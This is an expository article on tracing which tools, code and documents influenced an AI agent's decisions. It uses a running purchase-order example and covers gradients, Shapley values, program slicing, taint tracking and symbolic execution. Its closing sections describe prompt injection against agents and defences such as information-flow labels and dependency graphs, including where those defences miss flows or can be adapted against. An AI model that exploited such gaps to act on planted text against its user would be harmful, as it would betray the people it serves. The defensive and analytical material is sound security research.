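# Tracing influence through the tools, code and documents that an AI agent uses

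## Models, programs and documents in one computation

An AI agent is a large language model (a neural network that continues text) that an ordinary program runs in a loop, so that the model's output can start a search, run code or change a file. The agent's result depends partly on the neural network and partly on the code interpreters, search engines, databases, retrieved documents and live websites it uses. Tracing influence through an agent means working out which of these parts an outcome depended on, and how much. An auditor reviewing a refused payment needs to do this, as does an engineer looking for the data source that led a system to a wrong result. Standard mathematics provides a starting point inside a neural network, but database rows and lines of code have no neurons to examine, and the methods for tracing their influence come from software engineering, statistics and game theory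 as well as machine learning.

### The agent loop and its record

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into the model and a harness, the code that builds the model's input, calls the tools and keeps track of the task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Software converts this text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text in a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. The request is only text, so the harness has to recognise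 it, execute the call, append the tool's output to the prompt and query the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

A model receives a tool's output but not the code that produces it. In Educated Guesswork's programming tutorial *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a small model has access to a tool called read_temperature, and the agent reports that the living room is at 25°C. The tool had no thermometer and returned 25 every time. The model received only the tool's name, its description and the text "25", so studying the model alone could not have revealed that the answer came from a constant in the tool's code.

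The ordered record of a run is its trajectory. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the notation

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is a model output (a tool call or the final response) and each later $o_t$ is what came back from the environment. Every returned observation comes from a probability distribution that depends on the history and the latest output, which leaves room for tools whose answers vary by chance.

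A saved transcript may be incomplete. Codex can modify files on the user's machine, so part of its result is outside the text. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and later model calls use that list. An investigator therefore needs the exact input of each model call, which may differ from the visible conversation.

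### Activations, gradients, attribution and intervention

A neural network has weights, which are numbers set by training that stay the same from run to run, and activations, which are numbers the network computes layer by layer from its weights and a particular input. A gradient is a list of derivatives that gives the rate at which an output would change if each of many earlier quantities changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes gradients by the chain rule, starting at the output and multiplying the local derivatives of each step on the way back. If one of the derivatives on a path is zero, that path contributes nothing to the gradients of the quantities before that step.

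Attribution assigns responsibility for an outcome to earlier inputs or steps. The inputs are the natural candidates for a single prediction, but not for an agent's run, where the question may be why the agent picked one tool over another or where a wrong figure got in. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings. On a static classification task, standard attribution methods ranked the input features stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On agent benchmarks, the same family of methods identified broad traits associated with success across many runs, but did not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a single run. As an alternative, the paper used a language model to check each log against a list of rules. This identified particular violations, but the labels are judgements about a log and don't measure causal effects.

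*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) distinguishes finding the error that made a run fail from finding what led the agent to a given action, whether or not anything went wrong.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one step while everything before it stays fixed. Inside a model, the usual form is activation patching, which tests the effect of replacing an internal state (*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, 2026). Outside the model, an investigator might swap a retrieved document or alter a number that a database returned. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in the same run if one thing had been different, and interventions supply evidence for such claims. The size of the change also matters. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change, while an intervention tests whatever change the investigator chooses.

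### What can be known of a non-neural node

A non-neural node is a step computed by something other than a neural network. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) draws an arrow from one tool call to another when the first call's output supplies an argument of the second. A hybrid graph adds the model calls, the documents and the steps inside each tool, so that it covers the dependencies in a whole run. An investigator can find out much more about some of its non-neural nodes than about others.

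Pure code with visible source is the easiest case. An investigator can read every step. The output depends only on the arguments, so the investigator can also run the code on inputs that never occurred.

Interpreters and databases carry state, so a variable that the agent set ten calls ago, or a row that another user edited this morning, can change the answer to the same query. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe the environment's behaviour with a transition function, in which the next state depends on the current state and the action. If an agent writes a file at step 4 and a program reads it at step 20, the second call depends on the first even though no argument passes between them. A graph that follows only arguments will not include this link.

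A retriever scores documents against a query and returns the top few. The scores may vary smoothly, but the set of returned documents changes abruptly. If the retriever returns three documents, the one in fourth place has no effect on the model, but a slightly higher score would bring it in and push another out. A document's contribution therefore depends on how the other documents score.

Live services are the hardest to trace. A website or third-party interface may change between two calls, may have real effects such as sending an email or charging a card, and usually hides its code, so the investigator has little more than requests and responses to work with. Aghzal and colleagues ran a web agent on live sites and, at steps where it had chosen a valid action, removed that action from its list of options. The altered runs went to other pages and after a single step were no longer comparable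 with the originals.

Some tools come with labels that help with this sorting. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, defines four yes-or-no hints about a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether it interacts with an open world of external entities. An unlabeled tool gets the worst-case value for all four. A server can still mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the hints are only a reasonable first guess about a node.

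### An order and a spending limit

One small example will serve throughout. A company's agent checks purchase orders against a limit of 130 euros. The order before it is for 3 units of some item. The model requests a search of the company's documents, and the retriever returns two of them: a price list with a unit price of 40 euros, and a shipping note that has no bearing on the cost. The model then requests a check with quantity 3 and price 40, and the harness runs this code, in which the factor 1.2 adds 20 per cent tax:

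```
total = quantity * price * 1.2
if total > 130:
    return "over limit"
return "within limit"
```

The total is 3 × 40 × 1.2 = 144. The code returns "over limit", the harness appends those words to the prompt, and the model writes a message refusing the order.

The refusal is correct, and the task is to explain it. The price passes from a document through the model into an argument of the check. The tool then does the arithmetic and the comparison and returns a two-word verdict, which passes through the model into the refusal. The figure 144 exists only inside the tool, and the tax factor only in its source code. The shipping note was also in the model's input, but none of it went into the arguments of the check. The graph alone doesn't show whether the note affected the refusal.

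### Why backpropagation stops at the tool

The obvious plan would be to start at the refusal and backpropagate to the price list. It fails, for more than one reason.

When a model draws the token "40" from its finite vocabulary, no other token is infinitely close to it, so the draw has no derivative. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NeuroMAS* when they trained networks of language models that pass written messages to one another. Gradients flow through the continuous activations that a neural network passes between its layers, but Lu and colleagues could not differentiate the reward through sampled tokens. They instead used a method that adjusts each model according to the probability it gave to its own output.

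Suppose an investigator sets that aside and treats the price $p$ as an ordinary real number on its way into the code. The arithmetic causes no trouble: the total is $3.6p$, so it rises by 3.60 euros for each euro on the price. The comparison does. Write the verdict as 1 for "over limit" and 0 for "within limit", and vary the price with the quantity held at 3:

| Unit price (euros) | Total (euros) | Verdict |
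|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144.00 | over limit |
| 39 | 140.40 | over limit |
| 37 | 133.20 | over limit |
| 36 | 129.60 | within limit |
| 30 | 108.00 | within limit |

The verdict does not change when the price is near 40 euros, so its derivative with respect to the total is zero. The chain rule multiplies this by 3.6, so the gradient for the price is also zero. The same holds at every other price except 130 ÷ 3.6, about 36.11 euros, where the verdict jumps and no derivative exists. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the derivatives of comparisons in general as well defined almost everywhere and "uninformative". Judged by the gradient, the price mattered exactly as much as the shipping note, even though a price four euros lower would have reversed the decision.

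Gradients also lose information when code branches. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), which is about simulations of many interacting individuals, not language models, describes how standard software handles an if-else statement: it evaluates the condition and records only the branch that ran, so the derivative for the other branch is exactly zero. In the order check, the line that returns "within limit" therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, even though a cheaper item would have reached it. A live service poses a more basic problem, because an investigator has no formula to differentiate.

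### Dividing a total between its causes

Finite changes avoid the vanishing derivative, but the change in the result must then be divided among the inputs. For example, a reference order, or baseline, of 2 units at 30 euros comes to 72 euros. The total of 144 euros is 72 euros higher, and we have to decide how much of that rise is due to the price and how much to the quantity.

Raising only the price to 40 brings the total to 96, a gain of 24. Raising only the quantity to 3 brings it to 108, a gain of 36. These gains add up to 60, but changing both raises the total by 72, because the extra unit also costs the extra ten euros, plus tax. Any rule that attributes the whole rise has to assign the remaining 12 euros as well.

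The Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, does so by averaging over orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the worth of a coalition $S$. The share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

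The bracket is what $i$ adds on joining $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the order example the players are price and quantity, and a player who has not yet joined keeps its baseline value, a rule that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) sets out under the name of baseline Shapley values. Two players have two possible orders:

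| Order of change | Price adds | Quantity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Price, then quantity | 24 | 48 |
| Quantity, then price | 36 | 36 |
| Average | 30 | 42 |

The price accounts for 30 euros of the 72-euro rise, and the quantity accounts for the other 42.

These figures hold only for that baseline. With a baseline of 2 units at 20 euros, the price would get 60 and the quantity 36, reversing the ranking. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and adds that tabular data rarely contain a neutral baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that there are many ways to turn a model's prediction into a game and that they give very different results, even though people often justify the Shapley value by a theorem that it is the only division with certain desirable properties.

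The players can also be whole tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) reran an agent with different subsets of its tools and defined $v(S)$ as the similarity between the resulting answer and the answer with all tools present. For the request to calculate (5+6)*3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 across repeated runs. The test questions were easy, each with an obvious right tool. The exact calculation needs $2^n$ subsets for $n$ tools, and with eight tools Horovicz sampled about 130 of the 256. These scores are coarser than those in the table above. Applied to the order, they would credit the search and the check but would not divide credit between the price and the quantity.

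### Four views and three disputes

Researchers approach these mixed computations in four ways. They analyse the program to find which inputs a result can depend on, pass credit backward from the outcome (with some substitute wherever the derivative vanishes), rerun the agent with one step changed, or look inside the model. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues object in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that methods for looking inside the model treat it as a closed system. The four approaches differ on whether scores for the parts combine into a score for the whole, whether a past run can be restored well enough to change a single thing in it, and what "would have happened" means when a tool's answer is partly random.

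## Analysing the program inside a tool

The figure 144 never appeared in the agent's transcript, but anyone who can read the order check's source code can work it out. A tool's code determines how its output depends on its arguments, so an investigator can compute which inputs matter rather than estimate this from experiments.

The case for analysing a tool's code is strongest where gradients and experiments are weakest. An investigator can read a comparison in the code even if it eliminates the gradient, and doesn't have to choose a baseline order. Reading a payment tool's code can't charge a card, while running it again might. Code can also show that an input has no influence. If it contains no route from the shipping note to the verdict, no note can change the verdict. Rerunning the agent can't establish this, because even if a thousand different notes all led to a refusal, another might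 not.

The original run has a language model in the middle of it. To see the methods at work on a complete program, suppose for now that an ordinary parser copies the price out of the document, and that the program also reads a delivery time from the shipping note:

```
1   prices = open_document("price list")
2   note = open_document("shipping note")
3   quantity = 3
4   price = read_price(prices)
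5   days = read_delivery_days(note)
6   total = quantity * price * 1.2
7   verdict = "within limit"
8   if total > 130:
9       verdict = "over limit"
10  report(verdict)
```

Line 7 sets a default verdict and line 9 replaces it when the total is too high, so this gives the same results as the original check.

### Slices

A slice is the part of a program on which a chosen value depends. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines it exactly, using a slicing criterion, which is a statement and a set of variables that the investigator picks. A slice is any runnable program that is made by deleting statements from the original and that still produces the same values for those variables at that statement, on every input for which the original halts. For the refusal, the criterion is the variable `verdict` at line 10.

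A slicer uses two relations to decide which statements to keep. A statement has a data dependence on another if it uses a value that the other assigned, with no reassignment in between. For example, line 6 uses the quantity from line 3 and the price from line 4. A statement has a control dependence on a test that decides whether it runs, as line 9 does on line 8. The slicer starts from the criterion and adds every statement it depends on, then every statement those depend on, until it finds no more. The verdict at line 10 may come from line 7 or line 9. Line 9 depends on the test at line 8, which depends on the total at line 6. The total depends on lines 3 and 4, which depend on line 1. The slice omits lines 2 and 5, and with them the shipping note. The slicer does all this without running the program.

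A statement outside the slice cannot have affected the verdict, but a statement inside it may also have had no effect. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. The proof places an arbitrary piece of code just before an assignment, which belongs in the smallest slice only if that code finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible, so practical slicers keep some statements that have no effect. If line 6 added `0 * days` to the total, a slicer that follows dependences would keep the shipping note, although no delivery time could change the sum.

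A slice also removes less code when the program's parts depend more on one another. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers, each with 500 to 900 executable statements, and found that the slices for different outputs shared much of their code. Most real tools consist of many procedures that call one another, and *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990) extended the graph method to such programs.

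### The slice of a single run

A static slice covers everything the program could do on any input, but an investigator explaining a refusal has one particular run. For that situation, Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, defined a dynamic slice, which has to reproduce the chosen values only on the recorded input, along the recorded sequence of instructions. Agrawal and Horgan (1990), in a paper with the same title, illustrated the reduction in size with a program that reads a number and computes a result by one of three formulas, depending on whether the number is negative, zero or positive. The static slice contains six statements, including all three formulas, while the dynamic slice for a run on −1 contains three statements.

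In the order check, the dynamic slice is only one line shorter, because line 9 overwrote the default from line 7. The difference is larger for tables of data. A static slicer usually treats a whole array as one variable, while Korel and Laski treated each element separately, because a recorded run shows which element the program touched. When they sliced a sorting program run on the input (2, 4), the slice for the second element contained only the instructions that read and printed the array, because the program never moved that element. If the price list had 5,000 rows, a static slice would show the refusal depending on the entire list, while a dynamic slice could narrow this to one item's row.

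A dependence graph with one node per statement can mislead when the program contains a loop. Agrawal and Horgan considered a loop that reads −4 and then 3, and uses one formula for negative numbers and another for the rest. In such a graph, the second output appears to depend on both formulas, though only one produced it. They therefore gave each execution of a statement its own node. The graph then grows with the length of the run, so they also designed a compressed version whose size depends on the number of distinct slices. An agent also runs in a loop, so a hybrid graph needs a separate node for each execution of a step. If the agent searches forty times, a single node for the search tool would mix up forty different results.

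A dynamic slice can omit inputs that would have changed the result. When the price is 36 euros, the total is 129.60, so line 9 does not run and line 10 reports the default from line 7. The dynamic slice for `verdict` therefore contains only lines 7 and 10, without the price, quantity or total. This slice is correct because those two lines produced "within limit" in this run, but a price of 37 euros would have led to a refusal. The static slice includes the price whether or not the order passes, so an investigator has good reason to compute both slices.

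*CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses slicing to help a language model repair bugs. It slices the failing test statically and the program under test dynamically, and gives the model the result instead of whole source files. In one bug, a text search found characters that the program had already deleted, because it searched the buffer's full capacity instead of only its current length. The dynamic slice revealed the one line that shortened the length. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, *CausalRepair* repaired 313 bugs and the next best system repaired 236, with every system using the same model. The gain can't all be credited to the slices, because *CausalRepair* also revises its patches over several rounds. The comparison also counts repairs and does not check whether each slice was right.

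### Labels that travel with the data

Taint tracking works forward from the inputs, while the slices above work backward from a result. The investigator attaches a label to data from a chosen source, and the tracker copies the label to whatever the program computes from that data. Suppose the investigator labels the price P, the quantity Q and the shipping note N. Line 6 multiplies price and quantity, so the total carries P and Q. The delivery time from line 5 carries N, and the program doesn't use it afterwards.

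The verdict is harder to label, because line 9 assigns the fixed text "over limit" without using any number. A tracker that follows only data would leave the verdict unlabelled, and the refusal would appear to have nothing to do with the price. This error is called under-tainting. To avoid it, a tracker can also copy the labels of a test to everything that the branch assigns. For the refused order, the verdict then correctly carries P and Q but not N. At 36 euros even this rule fails, because line 9 does not run, so there is no assignment to label. The tracker would have to examine the source code for variables that the skipped branch could have changed.

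Copying labels through tests causes the opposite error, over-tainting. If both branches of a test set the currency to euros, the currency gets the labels P and Q even though no price could change it. The expression `price - price` is always zero, but a simple rule gives it the label P. Such labels accumulate, and late in a long computation almost every value may carry all of them, so they no longer distinguish one source from another. Coarse labels make this worse, because one label for a whole document marks a result as dependent on the document even if the program used only one harmless field.

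A missing label therefore shows independence only if the tracker has a correct rule for every operation and every branch, including those that did not run. A label that is present shows that a route exists, but not how much influence passed along it. The labels P and Q on the verdict look equally important, and a surcharge of one cent would have produced the same kind of label. Some researchers track gradients instead of labels to measure the size of the dependence. Labels have a worse problem once the real model replaces the parser, because the price the model writes could depend on any token in its input, including the shipping note.

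### The condition for a refusal

Symbolic execution gives the most detailed answer of the three methods. The engine runs the program with symbols in place of some inputs and records the conditions they must satisfy. *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) describes the central step. When the engine reaches a test, it splits its current state in two, adds the condition to one copy and its negation to the other, and continues along both branches. The formula built up by the end of a path is its path condition.

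Let the price be the symbol $p$ and keep the quantity at 3. After line 6 the total is $3.6p$. At line 8 the engine creates one state with $3.6p > 130$, which leads to "over limit", and another with $3.6p \le 130$, which leads to "within limit". For each condition, a constraint solver can then find a price that satisfies it or prove that none exists. Dividing by 3.6 turns the refusal's condition into $p > 36.11$. Any price above 36.11 euros gives the same refusal, so this condition covers infinitely many orders that nobody ran. It also shows that the order would have passed if the item had cost 3.89 euros less.

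If the quantity $q$ is a symbol too, the path condition is $1.2\,q\,p > 130$. The threshold price then depends on the size of the order:

| Quantity | Refused if the unit price is above (euros) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 108.33 |
| 2 | 54.17 |
| 3 | 36.11 |
| 4 | 27.08 |

At 40 euros, ordering two units instead of three would also have avoided the refusal. An engine can search for such alternatives automatically through concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic". It runs the program on the actual input, collects the conditions along the path, negates one of them and has the solver find an input that satisfies the new formula. The result shows only how the tool would have behaved, not whether the model would have written an approval after reading "within limit".

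A known problem with symbolic execution is the number of routes it must follow through a program. Each independent yes-or-no check doubles that number, so a program that checks each of 20 order lines has more than a million routes. Loops are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues note that KLEE, a widely used engine for C programs, treats each possible number of passes through a loop as a separate route, so the analysis may never finish if an input controls the loop. Engineers can limit the number of passes, but they then lose complete coverage. They can also supply a loop invariant, a formula that stays true on every pass, but finding one automatically is hard and sometimes impossible.

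An investigator who wants to explain one recorded run avoids much of this difficulty, because the program took one route and each loop ran a known number of times. The resulting explanation is narrower, though. Suppose the check added up the lines of an order in a loop. The path condition for a three-line order would not cover a four-line order, even if the tool refused both for the same reason. The condition is sufficient for the refusal, but the tool may also refuse orders by other routes.

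Ordinary decimals can also cause trouble. *Neuro-Symbolic Execution*, a 2019 conference paper by Shen, Shinde and colleagues, reports that KLEE replaced symbolic floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, with 0 instead of reasoning about them. In a C version of the order check with a floating-point price, the total would then be 0, so the engine would explore only the route to "within limit" and miss the refusal that actually happened. Working in whole cents avoids the problem. The condition becomes 36 × price > 130,000, and the lowest refused price is 36.12 euros.

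### When part of the code is missing

All of this assumes that the investigator has the code. Suppose now that line 6 sends the quantity and the price to another company's pricing service, which returns the total:

```
6   total = pricing_service(quantity, price)
```

When the code of an external routine is not available, a slicer has to follow Weiser's rule and assume that the routine may read and change every variable it could reach. The slice is still safe, but it may contain far more than it should. If the program passed the service a complete order record that included the delivery time, the shipping note would return to the slice, whether or not the service used the delivery time. A taint tracker must either copy every label to the service's answer, which over-taints, or copy none, which under-taints.

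There are two common ways to get a symbolic engine past such a call. The engineer can write a stub that imitates the missing function, or the engine can concretize, which means fixing the symbols at particular values and making the real call. Here it would send 3 and 40, receive 144 and record that 144 is greater than 130. That statement is true, but it no longer contains $p$, so it describes only an order at 40 euros.

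Poor stubs can prevent the engine from exploring whole regions of a program. In the 2019 paper, Shen and colleagues describe a graphics library that calls an operating-system function to map a file into memory. KLEE's stub always returned an error, so the engine never explored the code that runs when the call succeeds, which contained several known vulnerabilities. In a program for internet name servers, the stub for another library function also always returned an error, and the engine stopped before it reached a known bug.

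### Learning the missing part from samples

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Neuro-Symbolic Execution* by Shen, Ramesh and colleagues (2018), proposed learning how the opaque code behaves. The analyst marks a stretch of code as a black box. The system runs it on many random inputs, records the inputs and outputs, and trains a small neural network to imitate the relation between them. The trained network becomes a neural constraint in the path condition, alongside the ordinary formulas. For the pricing service, the network $N$ would map a price $p$ to a total, and the condition for refusal would be $N(p) > 130$.

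An ordinary solver can't easily handle a formula with a neural network in it, so the method turns the whole problem into a search. Each symbolic condition becomes a loss, a number that is zero when the condition holds and grows with the distance from it. To find a price that would have avoided the refusal, the search needs $N(p) \le 130$, and the loss is

$$L(p) = \max(N(p) - 130,\ 0).$$

If the network is accurate, the loss is 14 at 40 euros and falls by 3.6 for each euro off the price, reaching zero at about 36.11 euros. Unlike the verdict, the loss has a useful gradient, because it measures how far the total is from the limit.

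Shen, Ramesh and colleagues collected up to 100,000 samples per program and trained a neural network on four fifths of them. They tested the method on 14 network programs with buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and produced working exploits for 13. In the one failure, an integer grew past its largest storable value and wrapped round to a negative number. The neural network treated integers as real numbers and had not learned this behaviour. In a second test, on 82 loops, the neural network learned 66 of the relations with more than 80 per cent accuracy, and the full system completed 71 of the 82 tasks from start to finish.

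Some of those 71 successes came from inaccurate networks. On 15 loops where the search succeeded at the first attempt but the network was less than 80 per cent accurate, the system still completed 10 tasks because the network had captured the general trend. That is good enough for finding bugs, since the analyst needs only one working input and can try it on the real program. To explain a refusal, the analyst needs to know where the boundary is. If the network's total were off by 2 per cent near the limit, or about 2.60 euros, the threshold price could be anywhere between 35.39 and 36.83 euros.

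Shen, Shinde and colleagues (2019) built the method into KLEE, and their tool switched to learning whenever the engine got stuck. On seven real programs, the combined tool found 33 bugs in 12 hours and plain KLEE found 17. The results are less encouraging for missing code, because only 6 of the 61 occasions on which the engine got stuck were calls to external functions without stubs, while 53 were loops that ran too long. The tool reached 159 suspicious places in learning mode and gathered enough samples for 64. It trained a network to at least 50 per cent accuracy for 29 of these, and 20 led to confirmed exploits.

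The sampling also makes the method harder to use on an agent's tools. The programs in the 2019 tests did not change anything outside their own files, so the researchers could run them as often as they liked. A hundred thousand calls to a paid pricing service would be expensive, and the prices it returns might change before the calls finished. To sample a tool that sends emails, researchers would need a test copy.

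### Using a language model as the analyst

More recent repairs use a language model's knowledge of code. Li and colleagues still divide the program into routes, but they replace the constraint solver with a language model. Their system writes each route as a short program that begins with an assumption, then asks the model whether a given property always holds at the end. This method can handle loops and library calls that are hard to express as formulas, but it doesn't provide a proof as the solver does, because the model's answer is only probably correct.

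*SliceMate* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for static slices. One agent proposes a slice, a second looks for missing or irrelevant statements, and a third makes corrections. The system doesn't need a dependence graph, which conventional tools construct separately for each programming language and often can't build for incomplete code. On 2,200 Java and Python programs with hand-checked slices, it was up to 22 per cent more accurate than the best competitor. This approach could suit the throwaway scripts that agents write. But a model may leave out a line that matters, so the absence of the shipping note from such a slice no longer proves that the note was irrelevant.

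*LLM as an Execution Estimator* (Pei, Kong and colleagues, 2025) most directly addresses the gap in what debuggers record. A debugger often has a record of an application's own steps but not of the steps inside the libraries it called, because recording those slows the program down or is impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a Java list holds text that the program can also reach under a second name. The program adds characters to the text under conditions that depend on the clock, and one character comes out wrong. The line responsible never mentions the list, and a second run at a different time might not show the fault.

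Their tool, RecovSlicing, takes the partial record and a question such as "which step last set the second character?" It first has a language model reconstruct the hidden contents of the list. To guide the model, it generates a tiny program with a similar call, records everything that happens in it, including inside library code, and gives the model the result as a worked example. It then searches the record for other names for the same piece of memory. Finally, it moves backward from the faulty step, has the model judge whether each library call on the way wrote the value, and returns the first match.

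Pei and colleagues tested it on more than 8,300 dependencies in three collections of Java programs. The precision in the table is the percentage of reported steps that were correct:

| Programs | Dependencies | RecovSlicing | Best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated programs, averaging 90 lines | 7,365 | 80.3 | 39.0 |
| Short programs translated from Python | 905 | 91.1 | 82.0 |
| Set from an earlier study of slicing | 100 | 98.3 | 59.9 |

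Rerunning the program with extra recording scored only 5.0 per cent on the generated programs, mostly because the recording ran out of time or memory. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, RecovSlicing's accuracy was 93.9 per cent on basic operations and 68.5 per cent when the program used several names for the same data. Without the worked examples, the second figure fell to 43.5 per cent. Newer models may do better. Some failures came from missing information, as when the model could not tell which entry of a hash table was in slot 14.

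Each of these scores is for a single step backward. Tracing the refusal to the price list takes several steps, and if each step had an independent 80.3 per cent chance of being right, all five steps in a chain would be right about a third of the time. Pei and colleagues also added the tool to an existing debugger that works backward from a failure, and used it wherever the record lacked a dependency. The share of 489 real bugs from Defects4J that the debugger traced to their origin rose from 73 to 89 per cent, which gives some reassurance.

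The worked examples depend on running the library in a small program with full recording. This is possible for a Java list because its code is on the investigator's own machine, although recording it everywhere would take too much computing. The investigator can't do the same for the pricing service, which runs on another company's computers.

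## Extending program analysis across the model call

The ten-line program above used a parser to read the price, and the parser's code shows which document the price came from. The real agent uses a language model for this step. An investigator has a record of what the model received and what it wrote, but no readable rule connects a phrase in the input with a word in the output. Slicing and taint tracking therefore stop at every model call.

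If the price list contains "40" and the model requests a check with price 40, the number almost certainly came from the list. But if the list says "480 euros per dozen" and the model works out the unit price, no text in the list matches the argument. A document can also change which tool the agent calls without supplying any of the call's content. For example, the model might request a manager's approval instead of the automatic check because the shipping note says the goods are flammable.

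Influence is explicit when content from a source ends up in a later call, even if it is paraphrased. It is implicit when the source affects whether the agent makes a call, or which one, without contributing any content. Explicit influence resembles data dependence in a program, and implicit influence resembles control dependence, except that the branch happens inside the model instead of at an if statement.

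### Counting everything in the context as a cause

The safest assumption is that a model's output depends on all of its input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this assumption in FIDES, a system that protects agents against prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to make an agent act against its user's wishes. FIDES labels data to record whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. A model's reply gets the combined labels of every message and tool description in its input. A tool's result gets the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

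The same rule applies to the labels P (price), Q (quantity) and N (shipping note). Both documents were in the model's input when it requested the check, so the request carries all three labels, and so do the verdict and the refusal. This is over-tainting, and it gets worse with every document the agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the spread of labels through language models as an open problem, where the only safe assumption for now is that the output carries every input label.

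In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this assumption is wrong. They took 353 pairs, each made up of a value that a program inserts into a prompt and a sensitive operation later in the program, such as running code or querying a database. Reviewers judged that in 110 pairs the value could influence the operation. An analysis that treated every value as a cause found all 110, but only 31.2 per cent of the links it reported were correct.

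An investigator can apply the same caution before an agent runs. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a dependency graph from an agent program's source code. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and approval rules, and the edges show which components belong to an agent, what may run next and where data may flow. Ordinary program analysis misses many of these links because a developer may list a tool among an agent's tools without writing any code that calls it. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs from five popular agent frameworks. Each agent is a single node in the graph, so anything that enters the order agent may affect any call it makes.

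The researchers ran AgentFlow on 5,399 open-source agent programs and found 238 in which prompt content could reach a sensitive tool. They checked 100 reports by hand and confirmed 73. Another 25 contained a real path to a fairly harmless operation, such as reading a file, so 98 of the 100 reported dependencies were real. But among 100 agents that had powerful tools and no report, they found nine missed risks, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers or attached tools while the program was running. AgentFlow overestimates what the model may do but can miss code that it doesn't recognise, so a missing edge does not prove independence. Like a static slice, the graph covers every possible run, so it can't identify the edges behind one refusal.

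### Keeping a document out of the context

FIDES avoids some of the excess labels by changing what the model reads. When a tool's result would add a more restrictive label to the conversation, the harness stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness then fills in the contents. If the order agent handled the shipping note this way, the model would never receive the note's text, so the text could not affect its choice of tool.

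When the agent needs a fact from the hidden text, FIDES can have a separate model, with no access to tools, read the text and answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer limits the text's influence to one bit, which leaves an attacker little room to manipulate the agent. This should reassure an auditor less, because the choice between "over limit" and "within limit" is also one bit, so a single yes or no could account for the entire refusal.

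Costa and colleagues prove that their labels control explicit flows, but the proof doesn't cover information that leaks through the choice or order of tool calls. They argue that preventing those leaks too would forbid most useful actions after an agent had read anything confidential. *SPA* (2026) tracks this control influence by having the agent first write a plan with visible branches, so that every step inside a branch inherits the labels of the branch's condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal account of agent programs, warns that ignoring control flow is riskiest where data and control are interchangeable. This is true of language models, because the same sentence in a document can supply a fact or lead to a different action.

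These designs have to be in place before the agent runs. In the recorded order, the shipping note was already in the model's input, and an investigator can't remove it afterward.

### Having a second model draw the edges

After a run, an investigator can use another language model to identify which inputs mattered. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to turn an agent's run into the graphs of classical program analysis. A control-flow graph first records the order of the steps. A second model then reads the earlier prompts, tool results and any written reasoning, and identifies which of them led to each choice of tool. For the data-flow graph, which leaves out the reasoning steps, the second model identifies the sources of each argument. The software then merges the two graphs into a program dependence graph.

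For the order, a correct graph would contain a control edge from the user's request to the check, and data edges from the request to the quantity and from the price list to the price. The shipping note would have no edge to the check. AgentArmor also keeps a registry of what each tool reads and writes behind the scenes, so the graph can include dependencies that pass through a file instead of an argument.

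The researchers considered three alternatives to a second model, including using the first model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly it weights different parts of its input. They chose the second model because the alternatives did not handle special cases, such as a user telling the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In their comparison, they rate the second model's accuracy as high but its resistance to attackers who adapt to it as lacking.

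On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with prompt-injection attacks, AgentArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 41 to 3 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 73 to 72 per cent. These results are good evidence that the graphs help block attacks, but weaker evidence that the edges are correct, because the benchmark doesn't check the edges and a wrong one affects the results only if it changes what AgentArmor blocks.

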